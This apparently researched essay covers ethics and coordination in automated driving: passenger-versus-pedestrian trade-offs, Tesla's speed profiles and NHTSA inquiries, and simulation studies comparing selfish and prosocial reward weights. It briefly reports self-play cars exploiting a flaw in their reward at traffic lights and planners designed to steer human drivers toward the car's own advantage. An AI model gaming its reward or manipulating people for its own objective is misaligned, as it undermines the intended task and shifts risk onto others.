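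*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) raises the possibility that machines could suppress useful social norms that people already have. In its experiments, automatic braking made people more willing to give way, but automatic steering kept them from developing the habit of returning the favour. So it may matter which decisions the software takes over, as well as when the person makes the rest.

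### The Mercedes remark and the German commission

In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, the Mercedes-Benz manager responsible for driver assistance and active safety, appeared to promise buyers a car that would put its own passengers first. He told Car and Driver that if only one person could certainly be saved, it should be the one in the car. He reasoned that the car can't predict what will happen to the people outside after it is sacrificed, whereas there is less uncertainty about how to protect its occupants. He added that nearly all the engineering effort goes into preventing such situations.

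His reason is not selfish. If one manoeuvre would save the passenger with 90% probability and another would save a pedestrian with 50% probability, a planner with w = 1 would also save the passenger. But a general rule of saving the passenger first would apply even if the car could almost certainly save ten people on a crossing instead. Headline writers took him to mean the general rule.

Daimler, which then owned Mercedes-Benz, responded that it had made no decision in favour of occupants. It said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh human lives, that German law would not allow a choice for one person and against another, and that it aimed for the highest possible safety for all road users. This statement withdrew the apparent promise but did not explain what the car would do. Engineers who want to protect everyone still have to decide how the planner trades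 one person's risk against another's, even if they do so only by giving everyone's risk equal weight.

In June 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry and led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio published 20 rules for automated driving. The ninth, on unavoidable accidents, forbids distinctions by personal features such as age or sex and forbids setting victims off against one another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable under the rule, but parties involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

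The last part goes against putting passengers first. The car must not swerve onto the pavement to save its passengers, because they help create the danger it poses and a person on the pavement does not. That seems fair to the pedestrian, who gets none of the benefit of the trip.

The rule applies less clearly to a pedestrian who runs into the road against the lights. Some people seem to hold such a pedestrian responsible. In a survey reported in *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, most participants wanted the car to keep straight when one pedestrian suddenly entered the road and one passenger was at risk, and the explanation offered was that the pedestrian had broken the law. With ten pedestrians, the vast majority wanted the car to swerve. The rule also gives little guidance when two cars meet at a gap, because the passengers of both help to create the risk.

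### A dial for the passenger or one setting for everyone

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, proposed a dial that would let passengers decide whom the car favours. An egoistic setting favours the people in the car, an impartial one counts everyone equally, and an altruistic one favours people outside. The manufacturer would provide the dial and make sure the car follows it, while the passenger would choose the setting and bear the burden of that choice.

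The dial is in effect a control for w. Suppose that swerving would kill the passenger with 20% probability, and driving straight on would kill a pedestrian with 30% probability. The car should swerve if

0.2 < w × 0.3,

that is, if w is above two thirds. An impartial car (w = 1) swerves, and so does an altruistic one at w = 2. An egoistic car at w = 0.5 drives on.

The dial is attractive because it puts responsibility on someone with a stake in the outcome. Most people and many legal systems make some allowance for a driver who swerves in panic to save his own life. An engineer who decides years earlier that the car should kill a pedestrian to save its passenger is in no danger and has a weaker excuse. The dial returns the choice to the passenger, whose own life is at risk, although he too makes it calmly and in advance. But the pedestrian has no say in the passenger's setting.

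Gogoll and Müller (2017), in *Autonomous Cars*, argue for a mandatory setting that minimises harm to everyone. They expect personal settings to produce a prisoner's dilemma. In an example with invented numbers, A and B each own a car, and each is sometimes in the path of the other's car. Over a year, an impartial setting adds 2 in a million to the owner's risk of death. A selfish setting avoids this by adding 5 in a million to the other person's risk. The table shows each person's added risk in deaths per million.

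| | B chooses impartial | B chooses selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses impartial** | A 2, B 2 | A 7, B 0 |
| **A chooses selfish** | A 0, B 7 | A 5, B 5 |

Choosing the selfish setting cuts A's risk from 2 to 0 if B chooses the impartial one, and from 7 to 5 if B also chooses the selfish one. B has the same incentive, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose the selfish setting. Each then has a risk of 5, whereas each would have a risk of 2 if both chose the impartial setting. A law requiring the impartial setting would make both safer, so even selfish owners have reason to vote for it.

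Unlike a right-of-way rule, such a law would need enforcement, because an owner who secretly switches to the selfish setting becomes safer. Someone would have to check the software. The alternative is for owners to care about each other. A will choose the impartial setting without a law if 2 < 5w, which requires w to be above 0.4, equivalent to an SVO angle above about 22°.

The argument assumes that A and B are in each other's way equally often. Suppose A goes everywhere by car and is exposed to other people's cars only a fifth as much. Her added risk is 1 in a million if everyone is selfish and 2 in a million under the mandatory setting. The law would make her less safe, so she should vote against it if she is selfish. It could still save many lives overall, but its defenders would have to appeal to fairness rather than to everyone's self-interest.

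*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* also argues against free choice of settings and for government leadership. It warns that, if cars could tell people apart, owners would program them to save their own families or people like themselves. The German rule against distinguishing people by personal features would prohibit this, whoever chooses the settings.

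Giving all cars the same setting may help in ordinary traffic as well. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compared five ways of programming cars to be courteous. For two of them, traffic did better when all cars were equally courteous than when courtesy varied around the same average. Courteous cars could also benefit from their own courtesy, especially in heavy traffic. These results weaken the case for individual settings, although a simulation of courtesy between cars can't settle what a car should do when someone's life is in danger.

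In experiments by de Melo and colleagues, people who set a policy in advance cooperated more than selfish players would in the same game, which gives some reason to be less pessimistic than Gogoll and Müller. I expect this to help with courtesy settings but not much with life-and-death ones, where the surveys show buyers protecting themselves.

### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla lets drivers choose how hurriedly its software drives, although no car maker sells a car with an ethical knob. The software is called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. By late 2025, drivers could choose from five speed profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Tesla introduced Mad Max in October 2025 and said in its release notes that the profile drives faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry. Some drivers soon posted that it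 exceeded speed limits.

A speed profile is meant for the person inside the car, but it also affects people outside. Suppose a driver covers 5 km of city streets at 60 km/h instead of 50. The trip takes five minutes instead of six, but the braking distance is 44% longer because it grows with the square of speed. If two cars start braking equally hard at the same point, the faster one is still moving at about 33 km/h where the slower one stops. Much of the extra risk taken to save that minute falls on someone outside the car, such as a child who runs into the road.

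Mad Max doesn't necessarily lower w. Driving faster also increases the driver's own risk, and a planner that counted everyone equally would still go faster for a passenger on the way to hospital than for one on the way to lunch. A profile may give more importance to the passenger's time, with the same regard for everyone's safety. As with Waymo's retuning, we would have to see the objective to know which numbers changed. The effect on the child is the same either way, and the child can't tell whether the passenger is in a real hurry.

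Frequent lane changes resemble a prisoner's dilemma. A driver who weaves through traffic may gain a few places, while the drivers behind have to brake. If everyone chooses the Mad Max speed profile, they all have to brake more often and can't all gain places.

### What NHTSA has asked Tesla

NHTSA said in October 2025 that it was in contact with Tesla to gather information about Mad Max, and that the person behind the wheel remained fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. It had already opened an investigation on 7 October into FSD breaking those laws, covering about 2.9 million vehicles and 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla released Mad Max later, so none of those incidents could have involved it, though some could have involved Hurry.

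The reports mostly concern two kinds of behaviour:

- **Red lights.** In six crash reports, a Tesla using FSD approached a red light, went into the junction and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the cars had first come to a complete stop.
- **Wrong lanes.** In other reports, cars turned into opposing lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to enter a road past wrong-way signs.

Several of the red-light incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action, which suggests that the software misread something about the junction's signals or layout. If the cause were haste, with the planner giving too little weight to red lights, cars would presumably run them all over the country. Some drivers also complained that the car failed to detect or display the light's colour correctly, which also suggests a perception error.

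In December, NHTSA (2025) sent Tesla eleven requests for information. By then it had received 62 complaints from the public, up from 44 in October. For each crash, it asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including how the software classified the signals and lane markings, whether those classifications were correct, and what the software planned to do. These timelines could show whether the software misread a red light or recognised it and planned to drive through anyway.

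None of NHTSA's requests to Tesla mentions speed profiles. The agency asked for the software version in use at each incident, but not for the profile the driver had selected. Its requests for differences between configurations and for any other material details might cover profiles, but Tesla could plausibly answer both without mentioning them. This is a gap because comparing violations per mile between Chill and Mad Max would be an obvious way to check whether the setting matters. The comparison would need care, since people who choose Mad Max may also drive on different roads and intervene less.

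NHTSA extended the deadline for Tesla's answers from 19 January 2026 to 23 February, according to Ott in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. In March, the news site Electrek listed this investigation into traffic violations as still running. It also listed a separate investigation into crashes in poor visibility, which NHTSA had just upgraded to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage.

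NHTSA's position on responsibility resembles the idea behind the ethical knob, that the person who chooses the setting is responsible for the result. But the agency is examining whether FSD's manoeuvres come too suddenly for an attentive driver to prevent. If they do, a driver who selects a profile is responsible for decisions he cannot predict or stop.

### The school-zone petition

A newer complaint concerns Tesla's robotaxis, which have no driver to select a profile. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a file on a petition alleging that the robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The file covers an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs. The agency counts four incidents, three of them from social media, and no crashes or injuries.

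*NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA has 120 days from receiving the petition to grant or deny its request for an investigation, which puts the deadline at about 21 January 2027. If the agency grants the request, it opens a formal defect investigation, which can lead to a recall.

School-zone limits often apply only at certain hours or when a light is flashing, so a robotaxi could speed because it failed to detect that the lower limit was in force. It could also have detected the limit and exceeded it, as many human drivers do. Three videos aren't enough to tell which. Tesla could check by comparing zones where the lower limit always applies with zones where it applies part-time. If the cars speed only in the part-time zones, they probably have a detection problem. If they speed in both, Tesla may have tuned them to treat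 speed limits too loosely, in which case the risk to children comes from the company's choice rather than a passenger's.

Neither NHTSA's documents on these two cases nor the articles by Ott and Lambert link a speed profile to a crash. This is only weak evidence that the profiles are safe, because the agency didn't ask in its formal questions which profile was in use.

### Are sacrifice dilemmas a useful guide?

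Many engineers think questions about whom to sacrifice are a distraction. A car hardly ever faces a choice between exactly two deaths, and if it does, it won't know the outcomes in advance. It will usually do best to brake hard in its lane. Engineers save more lives by keeping the car out of such situations, as von Hugo said in his comment about prevention. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns that the surveys may not adequately reflect the real situation, so it would be a mistake to draw early conclusions from them.

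Bonnefon and colleagues agree that the scenarios are unlikely and that their surveys left out uncertainty. They reply that even unlikely events will happen once there are millions of self-driving cars, and that programmers must decide what the car would do whether or not the event ever occurs. They also expect these cases to get a lot of public attention because they are so emotional. I find the argument about programmers less convincing than the one about millions of cars, because a programmer can write a general rule such as "brake and stay in lane" without considering a dilemma, and that may be good enough.

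Ordinary driving also involves small trade-offs between the safety of a car's passengers and that of other people. When a car leaves a cyclist more room while overtaking, it moves closer to oncoming traffic and puts its passengers at more risk. Suppose that leaving an extra half a metre shifts a 1 in 100 million chance of death from the cyclist to the passengers. Nobody would notice this on a single trip. But if a company's cars overtake cyclists a billion times a year, its choice about that half a metre determines whether cyclists or passengers bear about ten deaths a year. Some motion-planning programs now explicitly divide this kind of risk among road users.

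*Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* varies how likely drivers and pedestrians are to be injured, instead of assuming certain death. De Melo and colleagues also argue that everyday conflicts between private and common interests may be more common than life-and-death dilemmas. Bonnefon and colleagues asked about lives, and de Melo and colleagues asked about air conditioning, but neither group asked how much extra risk to a cyclist people would accept to arrive a minute sooner. That question is closer to the choice a driver makes when switching the speed profile from Chill to Mad Max.

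## Simulated drivers trained on selfish and on shared rewards

Outsiders can't easily check how Tesla's planner weighs a passenger's time against a child's safety, but in a simulator researchers can set that weight themselves and count the resulting collisions. They train one population of simulated cars on each car's own results and another partly on its neighbours' results, then compare the two. This directly tests whether selfish objectives cause collisions, provided the two populations differ only in their rewards.

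### Learning while the other cars learn too

The cars start out unable to drive and improve by trial and error. Each has a policy, here a neural network that turns what the car senses into an action such as steering or braking. After a stretch of driving, a typical training program works out how much better or worse each action turned out than it had predicted:

surprise = reward now + γ × value of the new situation − value of the old one.

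The value of a situation is the program's estimate of the total reward from there on, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. Training makes actions with a positive surprise more likely and those with a negative surprise less likely.

This is fairly dependable when one car learns among drivers who never change, because an action's chance of working stays the same. It is less dependable when all the cars learn together, because each adapts to behaviour that the others may since have changed. Early in training, for example, the two selfish cars at the gap might both yield almost every time. Each then loses 6 seconds by yielding and almost nothing by going, so both learn to go more often. But with a crash counted as 298 seconds, going is the better choice only while the other car goes less than 2% of the time. If both now go 10% of the time, each loses 30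 seconds on average by going and about 6 by yielding. Both then learn to yield again, and the cycle can repeat.

*Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem and offers a partial remedy. The program trains one car for a few steps while the other cars' policies stay frozen, so the car briefly learns among others whose policies don't change. It then copies the new policy to all the other cars and trains the next one. Because of the copying, every car runs the same software, as in a fleet with one owner.

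### Five traffic scenes with one tuned mixture

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, simulated traffic in five scenes: a two-lane roundabout, an intersection without protected turns, a row of tollgates where each car must stop for 3 seconds, a road that narrows to a bottleneck, and a parking lot where cars may have to reverse to let others through. Each car succeeds if it reaches its randomly assigned destination and fails if it crashes or leaves the road. A wreck stays in place for 2 seconds, so it can cause further crashes, and a new car enters the scene.

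A car's own reward consists of its progress towards the destination, plus a bonus or penalty when its trip ends. In the selfish population, training uses only this reward. In the other population, a car receives

cos φ × own reward + sin φ × average reward of the cars within 10 metres,

where φ is the SVO angle. Because the second term is an average, each neighbour counts for less in a crowd. As Peng and colleagues write the formula, the average also includes the car itself. At 45° with four other cars nearby, each of those four gets only a sixth of the weight that the car gives itself, so 45° here means much less than equal regard for each neighbour.

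The training method, Coordinated Policy Optimization (CoPO), chooses φ by alternating between two steps. It first improves the cars' driving under the current mixture of rewards. It then estimates whether a slightly different φ would have led to a higher average reward for everyone on the road, and shifts φ in that direction. CoPO draws each new car's φ from a bell curve and tunes the curve's centre and width. The centre started at zero, which is selfish, and tended to rise during training.

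The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destinations, averaged over eight training runs. The last three columns show variations that help separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the training method.

| Scene (cars at the start) | Selfish | CoPO | CoPO with φ kept near zero | Neighbours' average only | Everyone's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout (40) | 70.8 | 73.7 | 62.4 | 65.7 | 0 |
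| Intersection (30) | 60.5 | 79.0 | 70.2 | 66.8 | 0 |
| Tollgate (40) | 82.9 | 86.1 | 60.5 | 57.3 | 0 |
| Bottleneck (20) | 72.4 | 79.7 | 71.3 | 71.6 | 0 |
| Parking lot (10) | 61.1 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 6.3 | 0 |

CoPO beat the selfish population in every scene, though in the roundabout the gain was no larger than the variation between runs. The biggest gain came at the intersection, where cars have to settle which goes first. Selfish cars tended to rush into the middle, jam and crash. CoPO cars more often yielded and queued, but they also cut in. In one recorded case, a CoPO car cut in, the other car held its course, and the two collided.

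Peng and colleagues report that the mixture improved safety substantially, but readers can't tell how many crashes it prevented because they show crashes only on a chart scaled between the best and worst results. Success rates are a poor substitute for crash counts because a car can also fail by driving off the road. All of these populations drove badly. Even with CoPO, about one car in five failed at the intersection.

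### What differed besides the reward

Besides changing the reward, CoPO adds networks that predict the rewards of the neighbours and of the whole group, and it gives different cars different angles. The population trained on the neighbours' average is a cleaner comparison with the selfish one, because both used the same training method. It did better than the selfish population only at the intersection, by 6 points, which is within the variation between runs. In the parking lot it almost never succeeded.

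More favourable evidence comes from CoPO with φ kept near zero. These cars were trained by the same method but had almost no regard for others on average, and their success rate was 6 to 26 points lower than full CoPO's. This suggests that regard for others helps once the method can make use of it. But compared with ordinary selfish cars, these cars had a success rate 10 points higher at the intersection, about half of CoPO's gain there, and 22 points lower at the tollgate. So the training method alone can change the results about as much as the reward does.

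Extra information is a less likely explanation for CoPO's lead, because all the cars sensed the same things while driving. Peng and colleagues also trained a selfish population with a method that used information about nearby cars to predict rewards. That population did better than the ordinary selfish one at the intersection but worse in the other four scenes.

The zeros in the last column more likely show a failure to learn than that caring about everyone is disastrous. Peng and colleagues explain that a car can hardly connect its own actions with the average reward of the whole group. Suppose that 40 cars' rewards vary by chance, independently and by similar amounts. If one car drives better, the average moves by only a fortieth as much as that car's own reward. The chance variation in the average shrinks too, but only by a factor of about 6 (the square root of 40), so the program needs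 roughly 40 times as many trials to detect the same improvement.

The group's average reward is a sensible goal, and CoPO uses it to choose φ. A partial mixture did better because the car's own reward is a clear signal for learning to drive, while the neighbours' rewards add some information about the harm the car does to them.

Peng and colleagues also tested the cars with unfamiliar drivers, by replacing some of the cars with ones that followed fixed rules. With a quarter of the cars replaced at the tollgate, the selfish population's success rate fell from 82.9% to 43.6%, while CoPO's barely changed. The selfish cars had apparently learned habits that worked only with one another. Peng and colleagues credit CoPO's robustness to the range of angles in its training, so the benefit may have come more from training with varied partners than from the shared rewards themselves. But with three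 quarters of the cars replaced in the parking lot, CoPO's success rate fell to 38.5%, below the selfish population's 49.7%.

### Making room for a merging car

Toghi and colleagues simulated a highway with four self-driving cars that learn and 20 human-driven ones, where one vehicle has to merge from a ramp. The human drivers follow standard formulas for keeping their distance and changing lanes. The starting positions make the merge possible only if the self-driving cars work together. One typically slows down and holds back the traffic behind it, while those ahead speed up to open a gap.

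In simplified form, each self-driving car receives

cos φ × own driving score + sin φ × (others' driving scores + a bonus if the merge succeeds).

The driving score rewards distance and speed and penalises jerky acceleration. Toghi and colleagues compared a group in which all the self-driving cars took other vehicles into account with one in which only the car best placed to make room did so. A simulated human drove the merging vehicle.

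| Cars that count others | Runs with a failed merge | Runs with a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All self-driving cars | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |
| Only the best-placed car | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |

When every self-driving car was selfish, the human driver failed to merge in most runs. A self-driving car on the ramp did somewhat better but failed in more than a third of them. In a companion paper, *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021), the corresponding figure was more than half.

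The crash rates almost equal the rates of failed merges because vehicles in the simulator cannot stop on the ramp, so one that fails to merge hits the barrier at the end. Toghi and colleagues chose this rule to exclude solutions in which cars stop on the highway. On a real ramp, many drivers would brake and lose time instead. So the experiment is good evidence that selfish cars don't make room, but the simulator's rule makes nearly every refusal end in a crash. On a short ramp in fast traffic, refusing to make room could still shift a real risk onto the merging driver.

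The design of the reward also weakens the comparison. The merge bonus is inside the part multiplied by sin φ, so a selfish car gets none of it, and Toghi and colleagues say that this bonus dominates the training. The considerate cars were therefore rewarded most for the outcome that the experiment measured. Cars that counted only others' ordinary delay and damage might have made less room. In the companion paper, Toghi and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the bonus by hand for this situation and suggest that future cars could learn it from experience.

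Making room slowed the cars behind, but both human-driven and self-driving cars travelled further on average than when the self-driving cars were selfish. Toghi and colleagues also trained populations at different angles and found the fewest crashes and failed merges somewhere between 0° and 90°. A car at 90° gives its own driving no weight, so this result doesn't mean that equal regard is too much. Toghi and colleagues warn that too much altruism can keep a car from learning basic driving skills.

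The poor result with a single considerate car suggests that one company may struggle to improve traffic alone. If its cars make room while its rivals' cars close the gap, the merging driver may be no better off. But the setting exaggerates the problem, because Toghi and colleagues chose merges that no single car could make possible.

### When the other car's cooperativeness is hidden

A self-driving car in these merges could count on the other self-driving cars being as cooperative as it was. Killing, Villaflor and Dolan (2021) dropped that assumption in *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*. Two simulated cars meet head-on in a narrow street, much as the Waymo and the Zoox did in Austin. Neither has priority, they cannot communicate, and neither can observe how cooperative the other is. After training with opponents of varying cooperativeness,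 the cars got through in over 99% of runs.

The result suggests that a car can avoid a standoff with an inconsiderate opponent if it has practised with such opponents and can respond to what the other car does. Real streets are harder, because cars from rival companies may never have trained together.

### Selfish cars that got along

Selfish training can also produce orderly traffic. In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, self-driving cars shared a three-lane ring road with simulated human drivers, and each learned when to change lanes from the reward

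weight × own speed − penalty for changing lanes.

The reward leaves out other drivers' speeds, although it includes a penalty for lane changes, partly because they disturb the surrounding traffic. The study compared the trained cars with ones that changed lanes by a standard formula, across 12 combinations of traffic density and share of self-driving cars. It counted an outcome as collectively good if neither group was more than 4% slower on average, and all 12 combinations met that standard. The road's maximum flow also increased.

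The gain depends on how closely the cars follow one another. The study assumes that a self-driving car stays at least 1 second behind another self-driving car and 1.25 seconds behind a human, while humans always leave at least 1.5 seconds. The average gap is 1.375 seconds if the two kinds alternate in a lane, and 1.25 seconds, about 9% less, if they form separate groups. A self-driving car that joins others of its kind can therefore help itself and leave more road for everyone else. The study estimates that human drivers received about 65% of the spare road space.

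This is a fair counterexample to the idea that selfish cars must make traffic worse, but it is weak evidence about collisions. A fixed formula controlled the distance to the car in front, so the cars couldn't learn to tailgate, and the study measured speed and flow instead of crashes. The cars also had little to compete for, since no car on a ring road has to cross another's path or reach an exit.

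### Larger-scale self-play

The cars in the 2021 experiment by Peng and colleagues trained on only about 55 hours of simulated traffic. Recent systems train on far more through self-play, in which a policy learns by driving among copies of itself. GIGAFLOW (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example, and *SPACeR* (2025) cites it as evidence that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving. According to *SHRED* (2026), GIGAFLOW trains one policy for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and makes copies of it behave differently mainly through extra inputs.

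More varied practice can reduce crashes enormously. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested self-play cars among drivers that followed a standard formula. Without any human driving data, the cars' collision rate fell as they trained on more maps:

| Training maps | Collision rate | Collisions that were the car's own fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.6% | 42.8% |
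| 100 | 34.6% | 28.9% |
| 1,000 | 10.1% | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | 7.6% | 3.8% |

Training on more maps cut crashes sixfold, so it is hard to blame selfishness for the crashes of poorly trained cars. A collision also hurts the car that causes it, so even a selfish car should learn to avoid most collisions with enough practice. The early comparisons may therefore have partly measured how quickly cars learn to drive under each reward. Someone would have to repeat those comparisons at the scale of GIGAFLOW to find out how much selfishness matters among competent drivers.

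More training doesn't remove every problem between cars. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) built on GIGAFLOW's ideas to train cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with inputs that varied the reward to produce different driving styles. The cars negotiated intersections without collisions, but they ignored stop signs, exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic lights and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. They also did worse than GIGAFLOW on two standard benchmarks.

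Relying on others' cooperation is dangerous even if the car isn't designed to harm anyone. A car trained only with copies of itself may learn that others brake when it pulls out. Among drivers who don't brake, it makes the same mistake as Google's test car, which expected a bus to yield. *SPACeR* warns that cars trained purely to maximise reward may also behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. It adds a reward for driving the way a large model trained on human driving would. This teaches the car human conventions, but its reward still doesn't include anyone else's losses.

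A little human driving data seems to help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, adding 30 minutes of it reduced the collision rate from 46.6% to 36.6% with 10 maps, and from 34.6% to 22.4% with 100. Three hours of data helped less than 30 minutes in both cases.

### Route choice in Ingolstadt

A selfish car can also cost others time without endangering anyone, by taking a route that slows them down. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, published in October, simulated this on the street networks of Ingolstadt in Germany and Provins in France. In Ingolstadt, 1,035 drivers repeated the same trips every day and chose among four routes each. After 300 days, 40% of them switched to self-driving cars, which practised for another 10,000 days. Each self-driving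 car received the reward

− own travel time − β × extra travel time it causes others,

where β works like the weight on others, w. To measure the extra time, the program reran the day without that car and compared everyone else's trips.

The table compares travel times with those before the self-driving cars arrived.

| β | Human drivers | Self-driving cars | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 1.7% longer | 3.7% shorter | 0.5% shorter |
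| 0.1 | 1.1% longer | 3.8% shorter | 0.9% shorter |
| 0.2 | about 1.0% longer | about 2.5% shorter | about 0.4% shorter |

On a half-hour trip, selfish routing delays a human driver by about 30 seconds, and a β of 0.1 reduces the delay to about 20 seconds. This comparison isolates the effect of the reward better than the driving experiments do, because only β changes while the training method and the cars' information stay the same. The improvement for human drivers is clearly larger than the variation between the three runs. Psarou and colleagues say that the self-driving cars gain too, but their gain of 0.05 percentage points is far too small to distinguish from chance. The simulated humans stopped adapting once the self-driving cars arrived. Real drivers would look for better routes, so the harm to them might be smaller.

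With larger weights (β = 0.5 in Ingolstadt and β = 1 in Provins), human drivers did better, but the self-driving cars and the traffic as a whole did worse. The Provins result is surprising. At β = 1, a car's own travel time plus the extra time it causes others equals everyone's total time minus an amount that its choice of route can't affect, so a car that minimised this sum perfectly would never choose a route that made the total longer than necessary.

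The problem may therefore come from how the cars learn, as it did when Peng and colleagues rewarded every car with the group's average. Removing one car slightly changes many other trips, partly by chance, and a larger β amplifies that noise. Hundreds of cars also learn at the same time and may all leave the same busy road at once. Neither explanation has been tested, but if either is right, the best β depends on the training method as well as the traffic.

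Considerate cars may also lose out to selfish ones. Psarou and colleagues gave the social reward, with β at 0.1, only to the 10% of self-driving cars whose routes mattered most to the traffic. Those cars' trips became 0.2% longer than before the switch, while the selfish self-driving cars' trips became 4.2% shorter. A passenger choosing between the two would have good reason to pick the selfish car.

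## Planners that estimate how selfish another driver is

Killing, Villaflor and Dolan trained a car to get past an oncoming car without knowing how cooperative that car was. Other planners estimate cooperativeness from how the other driver moves. This is useful because a car may get stuck at the end of a ramp if its planner assumes nobody will make room, or pull out in front of a driver who won't yield if it assumes everybody will. But a wrong estimate can cause a crash, and a selfish car can use accurate estimates to take advantage of drivers who are likely to give way.

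### Planning around the other driver's reaction

Most planners used to predict where nearby cars would go and then keep out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, started from the fact that drivers react to what the car does, so the car can choose an action for the reaction it will produce. Their calculation puts one choice inside another:

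- **Driver's response to a plan:** the action with the highest reward for the driver, given that plan.
- **Car's plan:** the plan with the highest reward for the car, given the driver's response to it.

The driver's reward is a weighted sum of features such as the distance to other cars and to the edges of the lane. Sadigh explains in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* that the software estimates the weights from recordings of people driving in a simulator. It looks for weights that would make the recorded driving close to the best choice.

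Suppose the car considers merging ahead of another driver. As in the two-car example, the driver loses far less by braking than by crashing. The inner calculation therefore predicts that he will brake, and the outer calculation rates merging ahead as safe and quick. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind him instead, as a poster by Sadigh and colleagues illustrates.

The same calculation led the car to block two lanes so that a driver would move to a third, and to back up slightly at an intersection so that the driver would go first. Nobody programmed these manoeuvres individually, and they can be courteous or pushy depending on the car's objective. According to *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), the car backed up because its reward was higher if the person went first. In a simulator study, the car earned significantly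 more reward with this method than when it treated people as obstacles, but that reward measures the car's objective, not the driver's.

Game theorists call this arrangement a leader–follower game. The car moves first, and the driver has to treat its move as fixed. The driver doesn't need to be considerate, since even a selfish driver brakes to avoid a crash. However, he may be looking at his phone, or he may consider himself the leader and expect the car to yield. By the time it's clear that he won't yield, the car is partly in his lane and has given up the chance to merge behind him. It can still avoid a collision if it replans soon enough and has enough of its own lane left.

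A later version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), reduces this danger by estimating the driver's style or attention during the encounter. The car inches forward at an intersection to find out whether it can go. This probing worked significantly better than passive observation. It should also be safer than going at once, because a small move is easier to undo if the driver ignores it.

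Drivers also yield less often as they learn how the car behaves. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), online participants repeatedly met a car that used a planner of this kind in three traffic scenes, and chose each time whether to yield or pass. They passed significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first. In the roundabout scene they rarely yielded, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. A planner that doesn't account for this learning will overestimate how often drivers will brake in later encounters.

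Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, address this with a planner that also estimates how its present behaviour will change the driver's future behaviour. Twenty people drove a simulated car alongside it, and over more than 25 encounters it maintained its influence better than earlier methods did. However, the researchers define influence as changing people's behaviour in a way that raises the robot's own long-term reward, so the method helps predictions stay accurate for longer but doesn't make the car less selfish.

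### Choosing a plan with an estimated angle

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, allow drivers to yield out of consideration as well as fear. In their model, each driver maximises a utility that combines his own reward and the other's according to his SVO angle, φ. The rewards cover things like delay, comfort and the distance between cars, and Schwarting and colleagues learned them from recordings of human driving. The planner then repeats five steps:

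1. Measure the positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles.
2. Update the estimate of each driver's angle.
3. Choose an angle for the car itself.
4. Find plans for all the vehicles such that each plan is the best response to the others.
5. Carry out the beginning of the car's own plan.

In the fourth step, the car no longer moves first. The driver responds to the car's plan, the car adjusts to that response, and so on until they reach an equilibrium. Calculating each round of adjustments can take too long on the road, so Schwarting and colleagues instead solve a single optimisation problem that includes the conditions for each plan to be the best response to the others, at least among similar plans. Safety constraints keep the planned paths apart, but everyone else's path is only a prediction.

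### One gap and two drivers

Suppose car A's lane is ending. A and driver B, in the next lane, are both travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and B's front bumper is 8 metres behind A's rear bumper. A needs 3 seconds to move across. If B makes room, B loses 2 seconds and A saves 6. (The numbers are invented.) B's utility from making room is

cos φ × (−2) + sin φ × 6.

This is positive if tan φ is above 1/3, which means an angle above about 18°.

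| | Cooperative B (45°) | Selfish B (0°) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of making room | 2.8 | −2 |
| B's action | Slows down at 1 m/s² | Speeds up at 2 m/s² |
| Change in the gap over 3 seconds | 4.5 m wider | 9 m narrower |
| Gap when A has moved across | 12.5 m | None; the cars overlap by 1 m |

The same 8-metre gap is large enough for A if B is cooperative but too small if B is selfish. A selfish B also wants to avoid a crash, but he closes the gap because he expects A to stay where it is. He might still brake at the last moment, but A would then depend on him noticing in time.

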